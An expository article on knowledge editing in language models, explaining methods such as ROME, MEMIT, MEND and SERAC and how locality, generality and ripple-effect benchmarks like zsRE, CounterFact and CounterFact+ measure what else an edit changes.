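# Testing What Else Changed: Locality, Specificity and Ripple-Effect Evaluations of Knowledge Editing, and Their Use for Steering and Fine-Tuning

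## How knowledge editing works and what its tests check

Knowledge editing methods change one fact, or a chosen batch of facts, in a trained language model without retraining it. A model learns facts from its training text and stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction of the next word. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Unlike a database, a model doesn't store each fact in its own cell. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) observe that each fact is spread across many weights and each weight affects many facts. An edit that changes one answer can therefore change others, and much of the field's work goes into finding out which ones. Developers face the same difficulty when they change how a model behaves rather than what it states.

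Zhu and colleagues gave the task its usual definition, which is to replace a selected subset of the facts in a model while keeping its performance on the rest. They decided against correcting the training data and retraining because it is hard to find every passage in a large body of text that supports the old fact, and retraining is expensive.

### Facts as triplets

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Louvre, stands in the city of, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, $o^*$, giving (Louvre, stands in the city of, Rome). This edit is counterfactual, meaning that it installs something false. Researchers often prefer counterfactual edits for testing because, if a model places the Louvre in Rome, that answer almost certainly comes from the edit and not from the training text.

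To test a model's knowledge of the Louvre, a tester has to write the triplet's subject and relation as an incomplete sentence, such as "The Louvre stands in the city of", and look at the word the model predicts next. The same triplet can be worded in many ways, and an edit can succeed on one wording and fail on another.

### The main editing methods

Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a few new examples, is the simplest way to make an edit. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the new facts alone gives high accuracy on those facts and almost zero accuracy on the others. Ideally they would have limited how much worse the model could get on every unmodified fact, but checking that limit during training costs too much. They limited the movement of the weights instead:

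$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before the edit, $\theta$ is the weights after it, $L$ is the model's error on each of the $m$ training sentences that state the new facts, and $\delta$ is the limit on how far the weights may move. If $\delta$ is very small, the edit fails and the model still places the Louvre in Paris. If it is very large, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning and the model loses other facts. Limiting the change in weights is also only an indirect way to limit the change in the model's answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier evidence that small changes in the weights do not always mean small changes in the answers.

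Mitchell and colleagues took a different route with MEND, short for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition. It follows a line of work in which researchers train a second, smaller network to do the editing; De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, had already trained one to predict the weight change for a given fact. MEND starts from the gradient, the list of small weight adjustments that ordinary fine-tuning would make for the new answer, and passes it through networks that have learned to reshape it into a better update. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns the gradient has $d^2$ entries, and $d$ can be around 10,000. But the gradient from a single input factors into two vectors of length $d$, so the reshaping networks need to handle only $2d$ numbers. Their training minimizes

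$$c_e\,\bigl[-\log p_{\text{after}}(y'\mid x')\bigr]\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{before}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\Vert\,p_{\text{after}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\bigr)$$

The first term falls as the edited model becomes more likely to give the new answer $y'$ to a rephrased question $x'$. The second penalizes any change in the model's predictions on a randomly drawn input $x_{\text{loc}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. The constant $c_e$, which Mitchell and colleagues set to 0.1, sets the balance between the two terms. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 88% of MEND's edits succeeded on a text-continuation task, against 80% for fine-tuning, and MEND did about a quarter as much damage to the model's prediction of other text. Adding the same penalty directly to fine-tuning lowered its success rate to 36%.

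ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is based on a claim about where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the network's representation of a sentence's subject, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues treat one matrix in such a layer as a lookup table that takes a key vector representing the subject and returns a value vector carrying information about it. To make the model place the Louvre in Rome, ROME first averages the layer's activations over short texts ending in "Louvre" to get the key. It then searches for a value that makes the model continue with "Rome", while penalizing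 changes in how the model completes "Louvre is a", so that the model still describes the Louvre as a museum. Finally, it adds a rank-one matrix (the product of one column and one row of numbers) to the original matrix, chosen so that the Louvre's key yields the new value.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT computes the internal state needed at the last of these layers for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, closing a share of the remaining gap to that state at each one, and recomputes the states after every step because changing one layer alters the input to the next. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions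 with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when the edits were made one after another with ROME.

In-context editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, proposed putting the new fact into the prompt before the question, so the edit lasts only as long as that text stays there. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested a bare version in which the prompt opens with a sentence such as "The Louvre stands in the city of Rome". Zheng and colleagues also supply worked examples. "Copy" examples restate the new fact, "update" examples use it to answer a reworded question, and "retain" examples show a related question whose answer stays the same, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. According to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy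 Optimization* (2025), retain examples protect other facts, but too many unhelpful ones can push the model back to its old answer.

### The objective that ROME and MEMIT share

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT solve versions of one problem, which they call the preservation-memorization objective. In MEMIT's form it reads:

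$$\hat W=\arg\min_{W}\ \underbrace{\lVert WK_E-V_E\rVert^2}_{\text{fit the new facts}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert WK_0-W_0K_0\rVert^2}_{\text{disturb the old ones little}}$$

$W_0$ is the layer's matrix before the edit, $W$ is any candidate replacement, and $\hat W$ is the one the method selects. The columns of $K_E$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $V_E$ are the values those keys should produce. In the running example, these are one key for the Louvre and one value that leads to "Rome". $K_0$ holds the keys of associations to preserve, so $W_0K_0$ is the layer's current output for them. Each squared norm is the sum of the squared discrepancies. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight preserving old associations gets relative to fitting new ones. ROME has no such weight. It requires the new fact to fit exactly, $\hat Wk_e=v_e$ for the single key $k_e$ and value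 $v_e$, and minimizes the disturbance to old associations under that constraint.

The distinction hardly matters for single edits. Gupta and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit one layer of GPT-J on 1,000 facts, and both methods had an overall score of 92.34. Gupta and colleagues also point out that MEMIT spreads changes over layers in a separate step, which could be added to ROME.

Nobody has a list of the keys in $K_0$, but the solution needs only a summary of them, the matrix $C_0=K_0K_0^{\top}$. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues estimate this matrix from a sample of ordinary inputs to the layer. They give 15,000 as a typical $\lambda$, which in their version multiplies an average over the sampled keys, so the calculation can be read as weighing the new facts against 15,000 typical old ones. A little-known fact about another Paris museum contributes almost nothing to $C_0$, so the objective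 does almost nothing to protect it in particular.

The algebra also indicates where trouble is likely. Under the closed-form solution that Gupta and colleagues give for ROME, the layer's output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$(v_e-W_0k_e)\;\frac{k_e^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}{k_e^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_e}$$

The factor in brackets is the change that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Every other subject receives the same change, scaled by the fraction, which measures how much its key overlaps with the Louvre's. A subject with no overlap is unaffected. If the model represents the Musée d'Orsay much as it represents the Louvre, the Musée d'Orsay receives a good part of the change. The formula doesn't cover how later layers process that change. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AlphaEdit tightens the objective by allowing only edits that leave the outputs for $K_0$ exactly as they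 were.

These methods are thus all designed to protect other facts, whether through a cap on the weights, a penalty in training, a term weighted by $\lambda$ or a retain example in the prompt. MEND, for example, is trained to keep the model's outputs on randomly drawn inputs unchanged, so a test that also uses randomly drawn inputs checks it on what it was trained to do. Testers have to include other kinds of input to learn how an edit affects them.

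### Reliability, generality and locality

Evaluations of edits mainly use three criteria, which Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) state in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. Let $f$ be the model before the edit and $f^*$ the model after it, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer:

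$$\text{Reliability}=\frac{1}{|X^{rel}|}\sum_{q\in X^{rel}}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=o^*\right]$$

The set $X^{rel}$ contains the questions used to make the edits. For the Louvre, the question might be "In which city is the Louvre?", and the required answer is "Rome".

Generality applies the same formula to rephrasings of those questions:

$$\text{Generality}=\frac{1}{|X^{gen}|}\sum_{q\in X^{gen}}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=o^*\right]$$

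The question "To visit the Louvre, which city should I travel to?" would belong in $X^{gen}$, and the answer should again be "Rome". A model that passes the reliability test but fails this test has learned a particular wording without learning the fact.

Locality asks whether the model still answers other questions as it did:

$$\text{Locality}=\frac{1}{|X^{loc}|}\sum_{q\in X^{loc}}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=f(q)\right]$$

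A suitable prompt is "What is the capital of Japan?" The formula tests whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a model that wrongly answered "Kyoto" before the edit must still answer "Kyoto" afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues use a finer definition of locality, the divergence between the model's full probability distributions before and after the edit, which also captures changes in confidence when the top answer stays the same.

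None of the three scores means much alone. A method that changes nothing, for example, gets a perfect locality score. Jung and colleagues report an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters as a baseline. On counterfactual edits, it scored 0.008 for reliability, 0.005 for generality and 1.000 for locality, which gives a plain average of 0.34. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT each averaged 0.03 or less after a long run of successive edits, so the plain average ranks the unedited model above all three. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues combine their scores with the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one score is. The unedited model's harmonic mean is less than 0.01. The harmonic mean seems the more sensible summary, though reporting the separate scores is better than using either average.

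### The two standard datasets

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) introduced zsRE, the older of the two datasets in general use, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They attached natural-language questions to each relation to train systems to extract facts from text, including kinds of fact absent from the training examples. Editing researchers later reused the questions without the passages. Mitchell and colleagues used rephrasings produced by machine translation into another language and back, took plausible replacement answers from another model's top predictions, and drew the locality questions independently of the edit. For ROME, Meng and colleagues used 10,000 zsRE records, each containing one statement to edit, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

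A "zsRE result" can come from different kinds of test. The MEMIT experiments use the dataset to insert correct facts, whereas Zhu and colleagues used it to insert false ones, for instance that the Della Pia Glacier, which is in Antarctica, is on another continent such as Asia. Inserting correct facts is easier because the model may already know them, and Pohl and colleagues note that unedited models often give high scores to zsRE's target answers. The locality test is also easy to pass. In the ROME experiments, the unedited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and none of the seven editing methods or variants changed that figure by more than one percentage point. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because damage is most likely on related subjects and the questions can be about any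 subject.

They built CounterFact in response. It has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Each record has a false fact to edit into the model, which initially gives it a much lower probability than the true one. Each also has two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts, which are about nearby subjects and whose answers should not change. Three more prompts are for generating longer passages, to check that the edited model still writes fluent text and does not, for example, keep repeating the new object.

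CounterFact revealed failures that zsRE had missed. On GPT-J, unconstrained fine-tuning installed every new fact and succeeded on 96.6% of paraphrases, but the share of neighborhood prompts answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Constrained fine-tuning kept that share at 78.6% but succeeded on only 47.9% of paraphrases. MEND, trained on random inputs, dropped to 53.9% on neighborhood prompts. ROME did well on both, succeeding on 99.1% of paraphrases and 78.9% of neighborhood prompts.

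Testers also measure success differently on the two datasets. On zsRE, they usually check, token by token, whether the model ranks each token of the target answer first, so three correct tokens out of four score 0.75. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if it would produce "London". Pohl and colleagues applied both rules to the same CounterFact edits on GPT-J, made in batches of 16. Of four editors, MEMIT came first under CounterFact's own rule, with 0.866, and last under the token-by-token rule, with 0.312.

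### The same words for different measures

Papers also differ in how they use these terms. Most authors use "specificity" and "locality" as synonyms, and "efficacy" as another word for reliability. In the *MuEdit* experiments, Liang and colleagues instead use "specificity" for the share of edited questions that get the new answer, which is usually called reliability or efficacy, and report locality separately. After editing Llama 3 in five domains one after another, their method scored 0.88 on specificity and 0.63 on locality for zsRE. A reader who knew "specificity" from the ROME paper would wrongly take the 0.88 as evidence that little else had changed.

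| Source | New answer to the edited question | New answer to rephrasings | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues (MEND) | reliability, pooled into "edit success" | generality, pooled into "edit success" | locality, reported as "drawdown" |
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | efficacy | generalization, or paraphrase score | specificity, or neighborhood score |
| Jung and colleagues | reliability | generality | locality |
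| Liang and colleagues (MuEdit) | specificity | generality | locality |

Some papers differ in what they measure as well as in the terms they use. Drawdown is the fall in the model's overall performance on other data, so an edit that breaks ten correct answers and repairs ten wrong ones has a drawdown of zero, although twenty answers have changed. Definitions of generality also vary. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, such as which country the Louvre is in, while Jung and colleagues include only paraphrases. The same edited model could score well under the narrow definition and badly under the broad one. Readers therefore have to check what each paper counted before comparing numbers from different papers.

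## Deciding what an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Whether a question about the Louvre's country tests generality or locality depends on an earlier decision about which answers the edit should change. The edit scope is the set of inputs whose answers should change. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, "In which city is the Louvre?" is in scope and "What is the capital of Japan?" is out of scope. Other questions can't be classified from the edit alone, such as whether French kings once lived in the Louvre. They did if the museum moved last year, but presumably didn't if it has always stood in Rome, and the edit doesn't specify which.

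Putting a question in the wrong category reverses its scoring. If a tester lists "In which country is the Louvre?" as a locality question, a model that correctly infers "Italy" from the edit loses a point, while a model that still answers "France" gains one.

Some editing methods have to do the same sorting. SERAC, presented in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), leaves the original model unchanged and stores the edits in a list. For each new question, a classifier estimates the probability that it falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the question seems to be in scope, a second model receives it along with the best-matching edit and answers it. Otherwise the original model answers. Questions whose status is unclear also go to one of these two models.

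### How far edits reach

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ as the set of triplets that a model needs to add, alter or delete to reflect the world after an edit $\delta$. The number of these triplets, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, is the edit's severity, which ranges from slight to enormous in the paper's examples.

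One small edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then also become Carminowe's sibling, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should now include Carminowe. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same. The edit doesn't determine who Carminowe's mother is, because a full sibling would share Prince's mother and a half-sibling might not.

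Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami also changes the league he plays in, because Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. Cohen and colleagues add that it might change his country of residence. That is likely, since players usually live near their clubs, but it doesn't follow from the edit as the change of league does.

An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France has the widest effects. The Colosseum moves to France too, because it stands in Rome. Cohen and colleagues also expect the language spoken in Rome to change, but that depends on how Rome became French. Romans would still speak Italian if a treaty had moved the border last year, but probably not if Rome had been French for a thousand years. The right answers about Italy's capital and most of European history depend on this too.

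Severity is therefore ill-defined, as well as hard to count, in a case like Rome's. Counting it requires $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ to be one definite set, but each story about how Rome became French gives a different set. Cohen and colleagues generally expect edits to popular subjects to have higher severity, and they keep their tests manageable by checking only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. This limits the number of questions but doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the language of Rome is well within two steps.

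### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, the changes an edit requires. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use it for any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is logically connected to the target. They mainly study unlearning, which means training a model to lose its knowledge of a topic, and they want to know whether a model that unlearns anthrax also gets worse at flu and vaccines. An unlearning method aimed at one researcher might also suppress facts about another only because their names often appear together in the training text. Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, can't detect this because its questions follow formal relations between facts.

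The two meanings of "ripple effect" set opposite goals, since a good editor should produce all of the ripple effects in Cohen and colleagues' sense and as few as possible in Rinberg and colleagues' sense. It is clearer to call the first kind entailed changes, which logic or world knowledge requires if the edited fact is true, and the second kind spillover, which the edit does not require.

Having separate terms for necessary and unnecessary losses doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures them separately. Rinberg and colleagues measure how much accuracy falls on topics at various distances from the target, but this doesn't show whether the loss was necessary. They accept that some of it is, because models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so removing it completely would mean removing some of those pieces too. How much immunology should be removed along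 with anthrax is again a question about scope, which they leave to whoever uses the benchmark.

### The objection that some questions have no right answer

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the field has inherited an unsolved problem from philosophy. The problem is belief revision, or how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs when it accepts a new one. Applied to counterfactual edits, the objection goes as follows:

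1. A counterfactual edit usually conflicts with a combination of the model's other beliefs, as well as with the belief it replaces. "The Louvre is in Rome" is compatible with "Rome is in Italy" and with "The Louvre is in France", but not with both together.
2. A consistent model must give up at least one belief in the combination, and logic doesn't determine which.
3. No accepted rule determines it either, and a bare triplet comes with no context that would.
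4. A test question whose answer depends on which belief gives way has a right answer only if something determines the choice.
5. So some questions about the effects of a counterfactual edit have no right answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, give the opening steps a formal treatment. They call the beliefs that stay fixed during an edit the deduction anchor, $\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}}$. The anchor and the edit $\mathcal{E}$ together have a set of logical consequences, the editing boundary:

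$$\mathcal{B}\left(\mathcal{K}^{\mathcal{E}}\cup\mathcal{E}\right)$$

Editing then means deleting every old belief that contradicts something in this set, adding the edit, and drawing the consequences. If the anchor is empty, the edit rules out only that the Louvre is in Paris, so "Rome is in Italy" and "The Louvre is in France" both survive, and the edited model contradicts itself. If the anchor contains every belief that the edit doesn't contradict on its own, it includes both of these, and together they contradict the edit from the start. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so either choice ruins the model's knowledge. A workable anchor keeps one of the two beliefs and drops the other, and which one it keeps determines which country the edited model places the Louvre in.

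Liu and colleagues claim that earlier work holds either too little or too much fixed. They say that SERAC's edit scope covers only paraphrases, which amounts to an empty anchor, and that Cohen and colleagues keep everything that doesn't directly conflict with the edit. The second criticism seems too harsh. When RippleEdits combines an edit with facts about the new object, it holds those facts fixed. If an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, Rome would stay in Italy, so the Louvre would be in Italy too. This convention is sensible and gives a definite answer, but a model that kept the Louvre in France and moved Rome there would be just as consistent.

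Despite decades of attempts, there is no accepted rule for deciding which other beliefs should change when one does. Under classical belief revision theory, which dates from 1985, an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have never agreed on a standard for identifying them. David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to ours, which, as Hase and colleagues point out, works for some suppositions and not for others. It doesn't settle whether Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau would both be American or both Canadian if they were compatriots, or whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Two rational agents can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their background beliefs differ, and testers seldom check what the model's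 background beliefs are. An editing method also usually gets only a prompt and a target word, whereas a person who heard that Seattle's Space Needle is in London could ask who said so and why.

Liu and colleagues also tested for this problem in practice. They prompted models with sentences of the form "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked which country A is in. The models became less certain of their answers, and those with stronger reasoning seemed to lose more certainty. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of knowledge. But someone who accepts that Paris is near Tokyo probably ought to be less sure which country Paris is in, and a better reasoner would notice this sooner. A test that counted all lost confidence as damage would penalize the more sensible response.

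### Clear cases and merely probable ones

A defender of benchmarks can accept this whole argument and reply that testers don't need a theory of belief revision. They can leave out the questions that have no right answer and ask only those whose answers are the same under every reasonable way of accommodating the edit. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Prince Roger Nelson has that sibling too, because he is the same man. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, gives another example. If Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister of the United Kingdom, the answer to who is married to the prime minister changes.

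This reply is enough to defend benchmarks in general, but it limits what they can show. Clear cases are most common close to the edit and for low-severity edits, so a high score on them is weak evidence about a far-reaching edit like Rome's. Hase and colleagues would like to test such edits because they strain an editing method the most.

Testers can make more cases clear by supplying the missing context. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 discard edits that could never happen as future events and write a short account of how each of the others came about. For the Louvre, this might be a report that France had moved the museum to a new building in Rome, so Rome would still be in Italy and the museum's history would still include the French kings. Each edit comes with five questions. The account doesn't settle one of them, so the right answer to that one is "I don't know". The test therefore covers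 unclear cases too, although GPT-3.5 decides which cases those are. Models do badly on these questions. Even after Liu and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" where appropriate, its F1 score was 0.27 on text completion and 0.31 on question answering. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

Merely probable consequences, such as Messi's country of residence, need a different treatment, because the right response is a degree of confidence. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They generated sentences about people and things in which some facts make others likely (where someone studied, for instance, affects their occupation) and trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on them. They then fitted a Bayesian model, a statistical model that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability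 theory, to the same sentences. For a person $s$, it computes the probability of an occupation $o_d$ as

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\;p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

where $o_u$ runs over possible places of study, and $r_u$ and $r_d$ are the relations "educated at" and "occupation". The first factor comes from counting the occupations of everyone who studied at a given place. The second comes from counting how often the sentences say that this person studied there. An edit enters as a large number of extra sentences, 1,000 in one version, that place the person at a new university. The second factor shifts to that university, and the expected occupation shifts with it.

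The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. When an edit should also have changed another answer, such as the person's occupation, the model agreed with the Bayesian model 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edit. A larger model might do better, as Hase and colleagues say. Their result also shows a problem with locality tests. A tester could easily have listed occupation as a fact that a change of university should not affect, and a model that kept giving the old occupation would then have passed. Hase and colleagues know the right answers in their artificial world because they chose which facts depend on which. Real-world labels are much harder to get. Hase and colleagues ask, for example, how confident a model should be that a newly discovered vertebrate is venomous, and even experts could reasonably disagree about that.

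### Where benchmarks have drawn the line

Benchmark builders have also made mistakes with questions that do have clear answers. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited *MQuAKE*, in which testers edit some cases and leave the rest unedited. One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen. Another case, supposedly unedited, depends on his citizenship, but its label still assumes the old one. When Zhong and colleagues edited 100 cases in the standard set of 3,000, this invalidated the labels of 2,013 unedited cases, or 67% of the set. In a companion set about real changes over time, the figure was 76%. Most published scores were unaffected because researchers usually tested only the edited cases, but the wrong labels would have made any measurement of locality on the unedited cases unreliable. Edited cases also interfere with one another. With all 3,000 edited, 998 had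 labels that conflicted with an edit from another case, and this did distort published results. A tester who makes many edits at once therefore has to work out the scope for the whole batch.

Other benchmarks sort the questions reasonably well but then mix the groups in the scoring. *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FGVEdit, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. Each edit changes the answer to one question about an image, and other questions about the same image serve as tests. GPT-4o-mini judged whether changing the edited answer would affect each of the other answers, replying "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", although the finished dataset has only in-scope and out-of-scope groups. The benchmark's "specificity" score averages how often the model answers in-scope questions correctly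 and how often its out-of-scope answers stay the same.

They chose this average deliberately, but it is not a locality score. An unedited model scores at least 50 because it keeps all its out-of-scope answers. On the image-and-text model BLIP-2 OPT, SERAC scored 31.92, fine-tuning of the language component 24.21 and in-context editing 20.07, all below the unedited model's minimum.

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, later reported accuracy on logically related questions separately from the share of answers that stayed the same when they should have. MEND, applied to the model InternVL3.5, answered 70.9% of the related questions correctly but kept only 19.8% of the answers that should not have changed. VisEdit, which alters a model's internal representation of the image, scored 51.1% and 43.3% on Gemma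 3. Averaging each pair gives 45.4% and 47.2%, which would make two very different editors look alike.

Some answers that should stay the same are much harder for an editor to preserve than others. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, distinguish related from unrelated locality. Related locality concerns other facts about the edited subject, such as who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid. Unrelated locality concerns general abilities, which they test with mathematics problems, logical inference and sentiment analysis. After a single edit to Llama-2-7B, ROME kept 59.2% of the related answers and MEMIT kept 52.8%. In the ROME experiments, by contrast, no editor had much effect on the answers to zsRE's unrelated questions.

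Answers to questions about the edited subject that are unrelated to the edit can be even harder to preserve than answers to CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers about neighboring subjects but only 33.1% of answers to such questions about the edited subject, probably because its classifier learned to treat the subject's name as a sign that the edit applies. Training the classifier on counterexamples raised the 33.1% to 63.4%.

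An editor that does well on related questions can still do badly on unrelated ones. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, kept 89.0% of related answers after 1,000 edits to Mistral-7B, but large batches of its edits damaged that model's general abilities. Related questions also need the most careful labeling. A tester who collected them by asking about any relation other than the edited one would include "Which river does the Louvre stand beside?", whose answer should change from the Seine to the Tiber.

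## Testing neighboring facts that should stay the same

After an edit, it is easier to tell which facts should stay the same for other subjects than for the edited one. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome may also change which river it stands beside, but it gives no reason to think that the Eiffel Tower has moved, so a tester can ask where the tower is and expect the old answer. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts likewise ask about other subjects and expect the old answers.

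### How CounterFact builds its prompts

Meng and colleagues start from the object that the edit removes, such as Paris when the edit changes the Louvre's location. They query Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation to that object, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Champs-Élysées. They put these subjects into ready-made sentences for the relation and sample ten of the resulting prompts. In symbols, if an edit replaces $(s,r,o)$ with $(s,r,o^*)$, the neighbors are the subjects $s'$ for which $(s',r,o)$ is true.

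One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Its ten neighborhood prompts include "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" and "The native language of Montesquieu is". Three are about the politician François Bayrou, so the set covers only eight people.

Meng and colleagues chose such subjects over random ones because a model is likely to represent them similarly to the edited subject. ROME's update affects similar subjects most, so damage should appear among these neighbors first. But every prompt in a record has the same correct answer. The Louvre's neighbors, for example, are all in Paris, so testing them can't show whether the model now also places the British Museum in Rome.

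### Neighborhood Score and Neighborhood Magnitude

The Neighborhood Score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives the old object a higher probability than the new one:

$$\text{NS}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathbb{1}\left[p_{\text{after}}(o\mid x)>p_{\text{after}}(o^*\mid x)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of neighborhood prompts. The Neighborhood Magnitude averages the gap between the two probabilities:

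$$\text{NM}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\left[p_{\text{after}}(o\mid x)-p_{\text{after}}(o^*\mid x)\right]$$

If the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and "Rome" 0.10 for the Eiffel Tower, the prompt passes and adds 0.20 to the sum in the second formula. If "Paris" then falls to 0.11, the prompt still passes but adds only 0.01.

On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues obtained these results, all in percent or percentage points:

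| Method | Neighborhood Score | Neighborhood Magnitude | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.1 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.4 | −6.2 | 87.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 70.3 | 3.5 | 48.7 |
| MEND | 37.9 | −11.6 | 65.4 |
| ROME | 75.4 | 4.2 | 96.4 |

The unedited model already prefers the wrong object on more than a fifth of the prompts, so the baseline for the other scores is 78.1. ROME lowers the score by less than three points. After ordinary fine-tuning or MEND, the magnitude is negative, meaning that the model on average assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the true one, even for unedited subjects. The pattern is more extreme in GPT-J, where fine-tuning lowers the magnitude from 7.3 to −50.7.

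Generated text showed the same difference. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, then prompted it about another physicist, Robert Millikan, whose field the unedited model had wrongly given as astronomy. After the MEND edit, the model generated text that gave Millikan's field as medicine too, while after the ROME edit it still gave astronomy.

### Putting the edited statement before the prompt

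CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject, but real text often does, since someone who asks about the Eiffel Tower may well have just asked about the Louvre. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this the problem of "loud facts", where mentioning the edited subject leads the model to give the new object in answer to unrelated questions.

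To measure the problem, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each neighborhood prompt. The question about Montesquieu becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time and compared Neighborhood Scores on the two versions. The results for GPT-J were as follows, with the last column subtracting the unedited model's drop from each method's:

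| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The unedited model's drop of 0.20 can't come from an edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that it likely occurs because the added sentence contains the word "English", and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The same tendency presumably affects the edited models. Subtracting 0.20 from ROME's drop of 0.46 leaves 0.26 for the edit to explain, so attributing the whole drop to the edit would overstate its effect by more than three quarters.

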